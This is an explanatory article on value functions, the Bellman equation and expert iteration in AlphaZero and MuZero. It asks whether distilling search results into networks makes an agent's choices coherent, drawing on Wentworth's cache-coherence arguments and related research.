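# Does distilling search into value functions make an agent's preferences more coherent?

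## How stored value estimates can make choices inconsistent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a game-playing program or a robot controller learns to choose actions that bring it reward over time. In all but the smallest problems, the agent cannot work out the consequences of every possible sequence of actions. Most agents instead rely on a value function, a table or neural network that estimates how much total reward the agent can still get from a given situation. When some of these estimates are wrong, the agent's choices can contradict one another even though it has only one goal.

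Some systems combine such estimates with search, looking ahead through possible continuations before acting. The best known is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It uses its current estimates to guide the search, then trains its network to reproduce what the search found. Researchers call this training step distillation. They call the repeated cycle of search and training "expert iteration". Whether the cycle removes contradictions also matters outside board games, because one argument in AI safety is that agents behave more like coherent maximizers of some goal as they become more capable.

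### The Bellman equation

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, set out the standard vocabulary. At each time step the agent is in some state and takes an action. It then receives a number, the reward, and finds itself in a new state. A policy is a rule that fixes which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

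r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it arrives one step later. With γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, and the sum of rewards is sure to stay finite only if the agent eventually stops collecting them.

The value v(s) of a state is the return the agent can expect from it, here under the best possible policy. The action value q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Where actions have certain outcomes, and s′ is the state that follows, the correct values satisfy

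v(s) = max over a of [r + γv(s′)]

q(s, a) = r + γ × max over a′ of q(s′, a′)

These are two forms of the Bellman equation. When outcomes are random, the right-hand side becomes an average over them. Sutton and Barto give the example of a small grid with γ = 0.9, where any action in one cell earns a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell worth 16.0. The first cell's value is 24.4, which equals 10 + 0.9 × 16.0, as the equation requires.

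For a finite problem with γ below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation in every state. An agent with those values can act optimally over the long run by looking one step ahead and taking whichever action comes out best. If it has action values, it doesn't need to look ahead at all, because, as Sutton and Barto put it, action values cache the results of all one-step-ahead searches.

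Exact values are hard to compute. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Agents therefore use approximate values, often combined with search. A search expands the right-hand side of the equation several times into a tree of possible futures and uses estimated values for the furthest states it reaches. The search needs no estimates if every branch reaches the end of the game, but if it stops earlier, errors in the estimates can affect the decision at the root of the tree.

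### Checking a cache locally

A cache stores results that a program has already computed so it can look them up later. John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) uses the Fibonacci sequence to show how errors in a cache can be detected. In this sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. A program that applies this rule from scratch recomputes the same small numbers many times, so its running time grows exponentially with the position of the number it is computing. If it stores each result in a table, the time grows only linearly.

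Now suppose that something overwrites the sixth entry, so that entries four, five and six read 3, 5 and 11. Checking those three entries reveals the error without recomputing the sequence, because 3 + 5 is not 11. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every local relation of this kind holds.

When the check fails, at least one of the three entries is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. A wrong table can also pass every check, for example one with every number doubled (2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 16). Only the boundary condition, that the first two entries must be 1, rules that table out. If the boundary is right and every local relation holds, the whole table is right.

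Wentworth then carries the idea over to values with a number game. The player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns. On each turn the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would lead outside the range does nothing. A fixed list assigns points to the final number only. Trying every sequence of moves from one starting number means following 4¹⁰ paths, a little over a million. With a cache that has one entry for each number at each step, about 4,000 look-ups cover all hundred starting numbers.

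The four operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the entry for 23 at time 5 must equal the largest of the entries for those four numbers at time 6. Checking this takes only five entries. This is the Bellman equation again, with no rewards along the way and no discounting. The list of points directly determines only the entries for the final time. The relations between entries at successive times are the same whatever the player is trying to achieve.

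One bad cache entry can make several earlier decisions worse. Suppose the entry for 25 at time 6 is far too high. A player can reach 25 in one move from 23, 26 or 50, so one who trusts the cache will move there from all three, even when another move would have led to a better final score.

An agent whose values fail the local checks can still maximize a utility function over final outcomes, so Wentworth goes slightly too far in concluding that it does not. If we add 5 to every entry for time 6 and leave the rest of the table alone, the checks linking time 5 to time 6 fail for all hundred numbers. But a player at time 5 only compares entries for time 6 with one another, and their order has not changed, so every choice stays the same. A failed check proves that a stored value is wrong, but the error leads to a wrong choice only if it changes which option has the highest value.

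### Three items and an endless swap

In a smaller example, errors do change a choice. An agent holds one of three items, A, B or C, and can either stop or swap. Stopping ends the episode and earns 1 point for A, 2 for B or 3 for C. The agent can only swap A for B, B for C or C for A, and swapping neither earns nor loses points. The best plan is to swap until it holds C, then stop.

The agent, though, acts on a table of stored action values, and the table puts every swap at 4.

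| Item held | Stored value of stopping | Stored value of swapping | Correct value of swapping (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.43 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2.70 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2.19 |

In each row the agent takes the action with the larger stored value, so it keeps swapping forever and never collects a point. An observer would infer that it prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Yet its goal contains no cycle, since the points rank C above B above A. The inconsistency comes from the cached values and can fairly be called cache-induced inconsistency. Only the error at C does any harm. At A and B swapping is the right action, and the stored values only overstate how good it is. At C the agent should stop and collect 3 points, but it swaps because the stored value of swapping is wrongly 4.

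An agent that stored one fixed number for each item and always moved to the item with the higher number could not get into this loop. To swap A for B, B for C, and then C for A, it would need B's number to exceed A's, C's to exceed B's, and A's to exceed C's, so A's number would have to exceed itself. Wentworth makes the same argument with a cookie, a carrot and a pizza. The only way to avoid this contradiction is to give all three items the same number, but then the agent has no preference among them.

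Action values avoid the contradiction because there are six of them, and the decisions at A, B and C each compare a separate pair. No value appears in more than one comparison, so the inequalities don't form a chain. The contradiction also depends on the values staying fixed over time. If they change between swaps, each swap can be an improvement according to the values at that moment, and the agent can still end up where it began.

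Storing values by state does not by itself prevent cycles. Suppose the agent stored 4 as the value of holding each item and looked one step ahead. At C it would compare the 3 points for stopping with 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for swapping, so it would swap and keep cycling. Comparing items with each other on a single scale blocks the cycle.

The Bellman equation detects the error when γ = 0.9 but not when γ = 1. With γ = 0.9, the swap entry at A should equal 0.9 times the larger of the two entries at B, which is 3.6, but the table has 4. The gap of 0.4 is the Bellman error, and it is the same in all three rows. With γ = 1, the swap entry should be 4, so every row passes. Every row would also pass if all three swap entries were replaced by any other number from 3 upwards, because each swap entry is checked only against the next one in the loop, never against the points. As in the doubled Fibonacci table,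 the entries agree with each other but don't match the boundary values.

The problem also occurs outside toy examples, in tasks written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements that unfold over time. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) explains that the equation for these tasks can have several solutions when γ = 1, and that the false ones can lead a learner to worse actions. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) restates two classical conditions that together guarantee a single solution without discounting. Some policy must be certain to reach the end from every state, and any policy that might never finish must have a value of minus infinity from at least one state. The swap loop breaks the second condition because going round forever earns exactly 0. A fee of 0.1 per swap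 would fix this by giving endless swapping a value of minus infinity. The stored 4 would then fail the check against 4 − 0.1 = 3.9.

Even when the check fails, the size of the failure is a poor guide to how wrong the values are. An agent that swaps forever earns nothing, so a stored value of 4 overstates its actual return by 4 points. This value error is ten times the Bellman error of 0.4. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the Bellman error is a difference between value errors at consecutive states. Here that difference is 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. When neighbouring estimates are wrong by similar amounts, the errors largely cancel.

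### A network has no entries to correct

In the three-item table, anyone who finds the bad entry at C can overwrite it and leave the other five alone. Most interesting problems have far too many states for a table, so the value function is usually a neural network, which computes each value from a description of the state using weights that all states share. The network is still a cache in the sense that the agent uses it to look up the results of earlier computation, but it has no separate entry for C. Training can only adjust the weights so that the output for C moves towards 3, and the same adjustment moves the outputs for other states. Sharing weights lets the network give sensible values for states it has never encountered, but it also makes it difficult to correct one value without disturbing others.

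*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) defines value churn, a side effect of training, as the difference between the real network and a hypothetical one that changes its outputs only for the states in the current training batch.

A single update to stored value estimates can change an agent's choices in many states. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in agents learning to play Atari video games, including a variant of DQN, which trains a network to output action values. In that agent, one update computed from only 32 transitions changed the highest-valued action in roughly 10% of all states. When the team asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when the agent's scores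 had stopped improving, each update still changed the highest-valued action in about 5% of states. With classical methods that store values in a table, the highest-valued action changed only about once per state over an entire run on small test problems.

Those Atari agents learned from their own value estimates and did no search, so the percentages may not apply to a program like AlphaZero. In one control experiment, Schaul and colleagues replaced the moving targets with returns the agent had obtained, which turned the task into ordinary supervised regression, and churn stayed at a similar level. It dropped sharply only when they used a linear function instead of a deep network. Distillation is also supervised training of a deep network, so there is reason to expect some churn there too. However, churn fell when the gaps between action values were wider, which suggests that many of the switches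 happen between actions with nearly equal estimates, and some of those switches will barely reduce the agent's return.

The Bellman check is also less reassuring with a network, because in practice it covers only the states in the training data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2022 result by Fujimoto and colleagues that, on incomplete data, zero Bellman error is compatible with an arbitrarily large value error. The network can assign the unseen successor states whatever values make the observed equations balance. Strong play does not rule out such errors either. Sutton and Barto remark that TD-Gammon, which plays backgammon exceptionally well, might still choose badly in a large fraction of all positions, as long as those positions never come up against expert opponents.

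Search can produce better value estimates than the stored ones because it replaces some of them with rewards it finds along the way. A conventional search program uses the new estimates to pick a move and then discards them. Expert iteration keeps them as training targets, so the next search starts from a network trained on the results of the last one. In a table, these targets could overwrite the false 4s directly, but in a network every correction also unintentionally changes other values, and the next search builds on the result. Does repeating this cycle remove errors like the endless swap, or can they survive however long it runs?

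## Deciding what would count as coherent

In the swap example, the agent stores 4 as the value of every swap and never stops. Those values are wrong because swapping earns nothing. But suppose each swap earned 0.4 points. With γ = 0.9, swapping forever would earn 0.4 + 0.36 + 0.324 + …, which adds up to exactly 4. That is more than the 3 points for stopping at C, so swapping forever would be the best plan and the table would contain no errors.

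Someone who saw only the table and the agent's choices couldn't tell whether the agent was playing the original game badly or the altered game perfectly. So before anyone can say whether expert iteration removes contradictions, they have to decide what the agent's values or choices should be consistent with.

### Every value function fits some reward

The figure of 0.4 comes from rearranging the Bellman equation. If an agent moves from state s to state s′, its stored values are consistent on that step when the reward is

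r = V(s) − γV(s′)

For a swap, this gives 4 − 0.9 × 4 = 0.4. The same subtraction works for any state and any value function. To make the agent's choices optimal too, we give every action it doesn't choose a reward r low enough that r + γV(s′) is below V(s). The Bellman equation now holds in every state. In a finite problem with γ below 1, it has only one solution, so V is the correct value function for the reward we made up.

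If we start from action values, there is no freedom left in choosing the reward. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward reproduces a full set of optimal action values. Where actions have certain outcomes, that reward is

r(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of q(s′, a′)

The formula also covers actions the agent never takes. Picking a different γ changes only the reward that goes with each table of values, and doesn't rule out any table. In the comments on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth derives the same result for problems with a fixed number of turns by working backwards from the last turn.

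We therefore can't learn anything about an agent from Bellman consistency until we fix the reward, or at least limit which rewards we accept. If we fix it to the reward the agent actually receives, the Bellman error is the difference between the reward that would make the stored values right and the actual reward. For the swap, that difference is 0.4 − 0.

### Scoring only the final state

Wentworth instead limits the rewards, allowing any utility function over final states but no reward before then. Without discounting, V(s) must then equal the highest V(s′) among the states s′ the agent can reach in one step, and a mismatch can't be explained by assuming a reward for that step.

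For example, suppose the items game lasts a fixed number of turns. On each turn the agent either keeps its item or makes the one swap available to it (A for B, B for C or C for A), and only the item it holds after the last turn counts. If an agent always swaps, its choices can only be optimal if A, B and C are all worth the same, as in the earlier argument about one fixed number per item. But then every plan is optimal, so we can't infer any goal from the agent's choices.

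Whether the agent counts as incoherent depends on how we treat ties, and *Coherence of Caches and Agents* offers two conventions. Under one, an agent must choose at random between options of equal value, so an agent that always swaps can't be indifferent, and no utility function fits it. Under the other, an agent may do anything when options tie, but we exclude any utility function that gives every final state the same value.

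Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, adopt the more permissive convention. In their setting, the current state and action determine the next state, the agent sees the whole state, and its policy may also depend on the time. They prove that some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value.

Their example is a policy that always stays put in an environment where the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. An agent that starts in X stays there although it could have moved to Y, so X must be worth at least as much as Y. By the same reasoning, an agent that starts in Y and stays there shows that Y must be worth at least as much as X. This holds for every pair of states, so all states must have equal value.

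The general proof extends this to longer chains. From each state and time, the policy reaches one final state and passes over the others it could have reached. The policy is optimal for a utility function exactly when the final state it reaches is always worth at least as much as the ones it passes over. We can represent these comparisons by drawing an arrow from each final state the policy reaches to every alternative it passes over.

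- Suppose that by following arrows we can get from any final state to any other. Then each must be worth at least as much as every other, and all of them must be equal.
- Suppose that we can't. Put two final states in the same group whenever arrows lead from each to the other, perhaps through intermediate states. There are at least two groups, and the arrows between groups never form a loop, so we can rank the groups and give each its own value. The policy is optimal for those values.

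Many arguments for coherence use a money pump, a series of trades that drains an agent with circular preferences. A common reply is that nobody will offer those trades. Wentworth and Lorell's proof avoids this dispute because it needs no trades or opponent. It also allows for small mistakes. If a policy always comes within ε of the best possible result, each arrow allows a shortfall of at most ε. The policy that stays put could then be nearly optimal only if no two final states differ in value by more than ε.

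However, the theorem's condition is easy to satisfy. Suppose there is a fourth item, D, and the agent always trades D for A but otherwise goes round the loop as before. A utility function that gives D 0 and the other three items 1 makes every one of its choices optimal, so the agent passes despite the cycle. Wentworth accepts in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* that a cycle only forces the items in it to be equal. In a game with millions of possible final positions, an agent could contradict itself about nearly all of them and still pass because it reliably avoids one. It would be more informative to count how many differences in value between final states the agent's choices still allow.

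### Where the theorem stops applying

Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They expect random outcomes to be easy to add. Hidden information is much harder. If the agent can't see the whole state, giving each earlier state a single value for the agent to act on no longer makes sense, and the proof fails. The agent might also do things that look pointless from outside, such as changing the environment to store information for later. Chess and Go players see the whole board, so hidden information is less of an obstacle there than in poker, though a player's own move doesn't determine the opponent's reply.

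The theorem is also a useful test of coherence only if different paths can lead to the same state. One reader of the post pointed out that if the agent always starts from the same state, and each final state can be reached in only one way, then any path is the best way to reach its final state, so no behaviour could count as incoherent. Chess doesn't have this problem because different orders of moves often produce the same position.

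Paths can also stop merging because of how we describe the states. Another reader gave the example of a building with two doors and two prize rooms, where both rooms can be reached from either door. An agent that goes to room A from the front door but to room B from the side door has made contradictory choices between the rooms. But if the final state includes a record of the route, "room A by the front door" and "room A by the side door" are different outcomes, and a bonus for walking straight ahead makes both choices optimal. Wentworth agreed. Calling an agent coherent therefore means little unless we say which outcomes we are treating as different.

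A more basic objection is that the theorem assumes what it should prove. Coherence theorems usually start from preferences and derive a utility function. The classic example, from von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that preferences between gambles can be represented by expected utility if they satisfy four axioms. Wentworth and Lorell instead start with utilities over final states, and a commenter complained that this skips most of the work. Even the standard theorems may prove less than people expect. *There are no coherence theorems* argues that none of them shows that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies (plans that are worse than an available alternative) if it can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

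The commenter also asked why a very capable system should have goals of this restricted kind. Wentworth replied that almost any behaviour fits some utility function, but usually one about things close to the system in space and time. If a system makes and carries out long-term plans, he said, it has to behave approximately as if it were maximizing a utility function over distant things. The commenter objected that a system can have preferences about the far future without maximizing anything in particular.

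An agent can also care about both the final state and how it gets there. A reader of *Coherence of Caches and Agents* described someone who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act honourably all along. Such a person could fail a test based only on final states without being confused.

In his reply, Wentworth explains why the theorem isn't empty, but he doesn't show that capable agents have end-state goals. Board games largely avoid this problem because their rules score only the result, so the task of a program trained to win them is defined by the final outcome.

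### Counting the rewards a policy fits

Another way round the triviality result is to ask how many rewards a policy fits. Every policy is optimal for some reward, but some policies are optimal for far more rewards than others. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn this into a measure by comparing two ways of generating a policy. One picks an action at random in every state. The other gives every transition a random reward between −1 and 1 and then finds an optimal policy for those rewards. The score of a policy π is

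G(π) = P(π | random rewards) / P(π | random actions)

Nobody can enumerate all the possible rewards, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio with a classifier. They generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train the classifier to predict which method produced each policy. If it gives a policy a probability p of having come from random rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). When p is 0.8, G is 4, meaning the reward method is four times as likely to produce the policy, and when p is 0.5, G is 1, which is no evidence either way.

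They also use a version with sparse rewards, in which most transitions give no reward. This rules out many of the contrived reward functions that reward an agent for whatever it happens to do. The restriction is weaker than Wentworth's, because the few rewards can come at any point, not only at the end.

The toy experiment used 10,000 small environments with ten states, four actions, deterministic outcomes and γ = 0.9. In every state, one action left the agent where it was. Xu and Rivera solved half of the environments for sparse random rewards and assigned random policies in the other half. The most useful features for the classifier were, in order, how often a policy stayed put, how many states were directly reachable from those it visited, and how many steps it took to settle into a loop. The policies solved for rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach than the random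 policies did.

These differences make sense because an agent with a goal usually moves to a high-reward part of the environment and stays there, so it has reason to stay put in only a few states. A random policy with four actions will stay put in about a quarter of states or more. Xu and Rivera connect the result to work by Turner and colleagues, who found that optimal policies tend to keep options open.

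The measure depends heavily on the environment. When Xu and Rivera removed the special structure and made transitions random, they drew 10,000 rewards and found almost as many different optimal policies. The most common one appeared between one and three times. Ten states and four actions allow about a million policies, so a sample of that size could have missed moderate differences. Still, the sample gave a classifier very little to learn from. In the small structured environments, the classifiers failed to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones.

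Xu and Rivera then moved to Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states and six actions in which a simulated taxi collects a passenger and drops them off. The classifiers learned to distinguish policies trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense rewards, but they didn't detect circular behaviour. When the team changed 70 to 80 actions in trained policies so that the taxi got stuck in loops, which made the policies incoherent by Wentworth's standard, the ratings barely changed. The ratings also didn't change when the team altered every action but kept the taxi still wherever it had stayed still before. They concluded that the classifiers were responding to how often a policy stayed put. A measure like that would miss the endless swap, because an agent that keeps swapping never stays put.

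The team also ran 1,000 iterations of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation, and used the trained policies to guide the simulations. They had expected search to raise the ratings. In the main test, the classifiers rated the resulting policies about as coherent as the originals, but with less confidence, and less accurate classifiers tended to rate them lower. Xu and Rivera call these experiments inconclusive. Given the failed loop test, the ratings are weak evidence about whether search removes contradictions.

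Every 400 Taxi episodes, Xu and Rivera also measured the average size of the gap between q(s, a) and γ × max over a′ of q(s′, a′), which should be zero if rewards come only at the end. The gap grew during training. This looks like evidence against Wentworth's approach, but Xu and Rivera admit that the comparison is probably unfair, and the reward-recovery formula explains why. The gap is exactly the reward implied by the stored values, and Taxi gives rewards along the way. The reward is −1 for an ordinary step, −10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and +20 for a delivery. In most states two of the six actions are illegal, so a perfect table would have an average gap of about 4. A table of zeros, the usual starting point for this kind of training, has no gap. We should therefore expect the gap to grow as the agent's values become correct for Taxi.

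### Reasonable preferences that don't fit a fixed discount

The Bellman equation with a fixed γ can also be the wrong standard. Pitis imagines an agent that must walk along the side of a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. At each step it can stay on its path or jump down one level, but it can't climb back. He assigns utilities to several plans and works out which rewards the Bellman equation requires when γ = 0.9.

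| Plan | Assigned utility | Utility implied by γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path, jump down after one extra step | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| High path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path, jump down twice after one extra step | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

Waiting for one step on the high path lowers the utility from 70 to 60, so the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. A reward of −3 at every step forever is worth −3 / (1 − 0.9) = −30. On the middle path, the reward for waiting is 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and staying there forever is worth −20. The Bellman equation therefore ranks the middle path above the high one, although the agent prefers the high one by 50 points. Changing the fixed discount doesn't help, because the reward for waiting is higher on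 the middle path than on the high path by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1.

The assigned utilities are not obviously irrational. Pitis shows that they satisfy seven axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four and three more about planning over time. One of the planning axioms, dynamic consistency, requires an agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it takes the current action. The axioms allow the discount factor to vary with the state and action, and even to exceed 1 in places, provided that the distant future eventually stops mattering. A discount of 0.5 and a reward of 25 for each step on the high path give the required utilities for waiting one step (25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60) and for staying forever (25 / (1 − 0.5) = 50).

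This is consistent with the result that every value function fits some reward, because that result concerns only the best plan from each state and single departures from it. The recovered reward matches the cliff agent's utilities for all of those plans, but not for staying on the middle or high path forever, which a perfect agent would never do. Pitis warns that this mismatch could matter, because real agents often fail to find the best plan and may have to choose among worse ones.

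The description of the state also matters, as it did with the prize rooms. If the state recorded how many steps the agent had taken on its current path, the reward could vary with that count, and γ = 0.9 would reproduce every utility in the table. So when a simple Bellman equation doesn't fit, the cause can be the equation, the choice of states or the agent.

### Three tests to keep apart

The word "coherent" could refer to any of three properties, and each needs its own test.

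- **Values agree with one another.** Each stored value matches what the stored values of the next states imply, given the rewards on the way. This checks the cache internally, so wrong values for the final states don't count against it.
- **Choices fit some end-state utility.** At least one utility function that doesn't treat all final states as equal would make the agent's choices optimal. The stored values play no part in this test.
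- **Choices fit the trained objective.** The agent's choices are optimal for the reward it received in training.

The items game with a fixed number of turns shows how the results can differ. Suppose the final scores are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and each agent stores a value for every item at every turn.

| Agent | Values agree | Choices fit some end-state utility | Choices fit the trained objective |
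|---|---|---|---|
| Has correct values, except that every value for one turn is 5 too high | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stores 4 for everything and always swaps when values tie | Yes | No | No |
| Has correct values for the wrong scores (3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C) | Yes | Yes | No |

If a task scores only the final state and some final states are better than others, an agent that chooses optimally for the trained objective will fit an end-state utility. It may not fit one if the task also gives rewards along the way. If every swap earned 5 points, always swapping would be the best policy in this game, but the only end-state utility it would fit is one that values A, B and C equally.

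## How search results are trained into a network, round by round

Expert iteration trains a network to predict the results of a search and, in most versions, how games ended. No step checks whether the agent's stored values are consistent with one another or whether its choices fit a utility function, so any gain in coherence comes from improvements in those predictions.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. Each round has four steps:

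1. The network plays games against itself, which produces a set of positions.
2. From each position, a tree search uses the network's suggestions to look for the best move.
3. Training adjusts a network to predict the search's choices in those positions.
4. The new network guides the search in the next round.

As the network improves, it guides the search towards better moves, which the network then learns to imitate. AlphaZero works the same way, except that it also uses the search to choose moves in its training games.

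### Growing the search tree

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a predicted result, v, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Monte Carlo tree search then runs a series of simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The network evaluates that position, and the program includes the evaluation in the running average for every move on the path. If the game is over at that point, the program uses the actual result instead.

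A selection rule decides which move a simulation follows. Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulating the Distributions of Experience used for Self-Play Learning in Expert Iteration*, use the rule from AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. The simulation takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the move so far, and P(s, a) is the probability the network gives it. N(s, a) counts the simulations that have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in that position. The constant c sets how much the network's probability and a low visit count matter.

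Suppose c is 1 and 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move X was chosen in 91 of them and has an average value of 0.50 and a network probability of 0.8. Move Y was chosen in the other 9 and has an average value of 0.45 and a probability of 0.2. X scores 0.50 + 0.8 × 10/92 = 0.59 and Y scores 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/10 = 0.65, so the next simulation tries Y even though X has the higher average value. Y's bonus shrinks as it gets more visits, so the search will keep choosing Y only if its average value doesn't drop.

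In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. The search's policy, π, gives each candidate move a probability equal to its share of those simulations, so a move with 600 of the 800 gets 0.75.

The values in this tree differ slightly from those in the Bellman equation, which takes the value of the best option. AlphaZero's search averages over everything it has tried, although most visits go to the better moves. Silver and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that a network's evaluation errors tend to cancel out over a large subtree, whereas a search that takes the maximum passes the largest error up to the root. But errors only cancel if some evaluations are too high and others too low. In the three-item example, every stored value for swapping is too high, so averaging them wouldn't help.

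### The two training targets

When a game ends, every position in it gets two training targets. One is π, the policy that the search produced there. The other is the result of the game, z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then changes the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The value part, (z − v)², is the squared difference between the actual result z and the predicted result v. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won (z = 1), this part is 0.64. The policy part is a sum over all moves and is smallest when the network's probabilities p match π. The last part, with a small constant k, discourages large weights.

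For chess, Silver and colleagues trained the network for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, using 44 million games of self-play. The finished program lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional chess programs. To vary the training games, they chose moves in proportion to visit counts and added random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of each search. This variety matters for repairing errors because the value part of the loss only covers positions that come up in games.

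AlphaZero also doesn't test a new network before using it for self-play. AlphaGo Zero switched to a new network only if it won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero instead updates a single network continuously, so it can use a network for self-play even if the latest update made it worse.

A long game provides a search policy for each position but only one result for all of them. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains that having so few independent results can slow the training of values. This also slows the policy's improvement, because the search improves on the network's moves only when the value estimates it uses are accurate enough.

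### Consistent values as a by-product

AlphaZero's network learns to predict game results. Its loss doesn't compare the value of a position with the value of the next one, so training makes those values consistent only as far as the predictions are right.

Suppose one unchanging player produced all the games and the network had learned the exact average result from every position. The network's predictions would then automatically satisfy a Bellman equation for that player, because the average result from a position is the average of the results from the positions that can come next, weighted by how often the player moves to each. They would satisfy the equation for best play only if the player also picked the best move every time.

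When training uses a limited number of games, the values of neighbouring positions can easily be inconsistent. Suppose the program reaches position X in only one game, moves to position Y and loses. It also reaches Y by other routes in 99 other games, and across all 100 games it wins 60 and loses 40. From the program's side, the average result for Y is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2, while the only result for X is −1. If the program always moves from X to Y, the two positions should have the same value, but training pulls X's value towards −1 and Y's towards 0.2. More games through X would close the gap. *A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, describes the full-game target as unbiased but high in variance, meaning that it is right on average but any one result is noisy.

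The training data also mix results from different versions of the policy. Soemers and colleagues point out that the store of past games keeps examples from older versions until newer examples replace them. The results for X may therefore come mostly from a weak early version, and the results for Y from a stronger one.

The network's two outputs, the policy p and the value v, can also disagree. Plaat, Kosters and Preuss (2020), in *Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey*, explain that when policy and value are stored in a table, a simple look-up usually gives one from the other, but that neural networks weaken this connection. AlphaZero's loss fits p to the search's visit counts and v to game results, so the move with the highest p can lead to a position that has a lower v than the position after another move. Two agents with the same network could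 therefore behave differently if one chose moves by p and the other by v.

### Targets that include stored estimates

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, can train its values in a way that is closer to the Bellman equation. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, designed it to work without being given the rules. It learns its own model of how actions lead to rewards and later situations, and searches inside that model. Its value target for time t is

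z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where u₁ to uₙ are the next n rewards the agent actually received and ν is the search's estimate of the value after those n steps. Using an estimate in place of the rest of the game is called bootstrapping.

For Atari games, Schrittwieser and colleagues set n to 10 and γ to 0.997. Since 0.997¹⁰ is about 0.97, the target includes about 97% of the search's estimate from ten steps later, and the same share of any error in it. Training therefore pulls each value towards agreement with the later one. For board games, they used the game's final result instead, as AlphaZero does.

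MuZero's search also differs from AlphaZero's when a simulation reaches the end of a game. AlphaZero takes the result from the rules, while MuZero still uses the network's prediction and can continue the simulation past the end. The correct values for final states have to come from training, so MuZero's search can't rely on them from the start.

Several related systems bootstrap too, so the name "AlphaZero-style" doesn't settle how a program learns its values. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) used n-step targets for MuZero even in Go. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) did the same in an AlphaZero implementation, with the network's own value at the end of the n steps. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) combines the two approaches with a setting λ between 0 and 1:

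zₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v̄ₜ₊₁ + λzₜ₊₁]

Here rₜ is the reward for the current step and v̄ₜ₊₁ is the search's value for the next state. With λ = 0, the target is one reward plus the discounted value of the next state, much as in the Bellman equation. With λ = 1, it uses the rewards the agent collected up to the end of the stored stretch of play, and adds an estimate only if the game had not ended. The choice of λ therefore affects whether training favours agreement between values or agreement with results.

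Stored search results also go out of date, because a policy from an early search with a weak network can remain in the data as a target. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze reruns the search from old positions with the latest network, and 80% of its training updates use the fresh policy. Its value target consists of five recorded rewards followed by an estimate from a recent copy of the network. The old games don't change, so those five rewards still result from moves that an older version of the network chose, and positions that no game reached still get no target.

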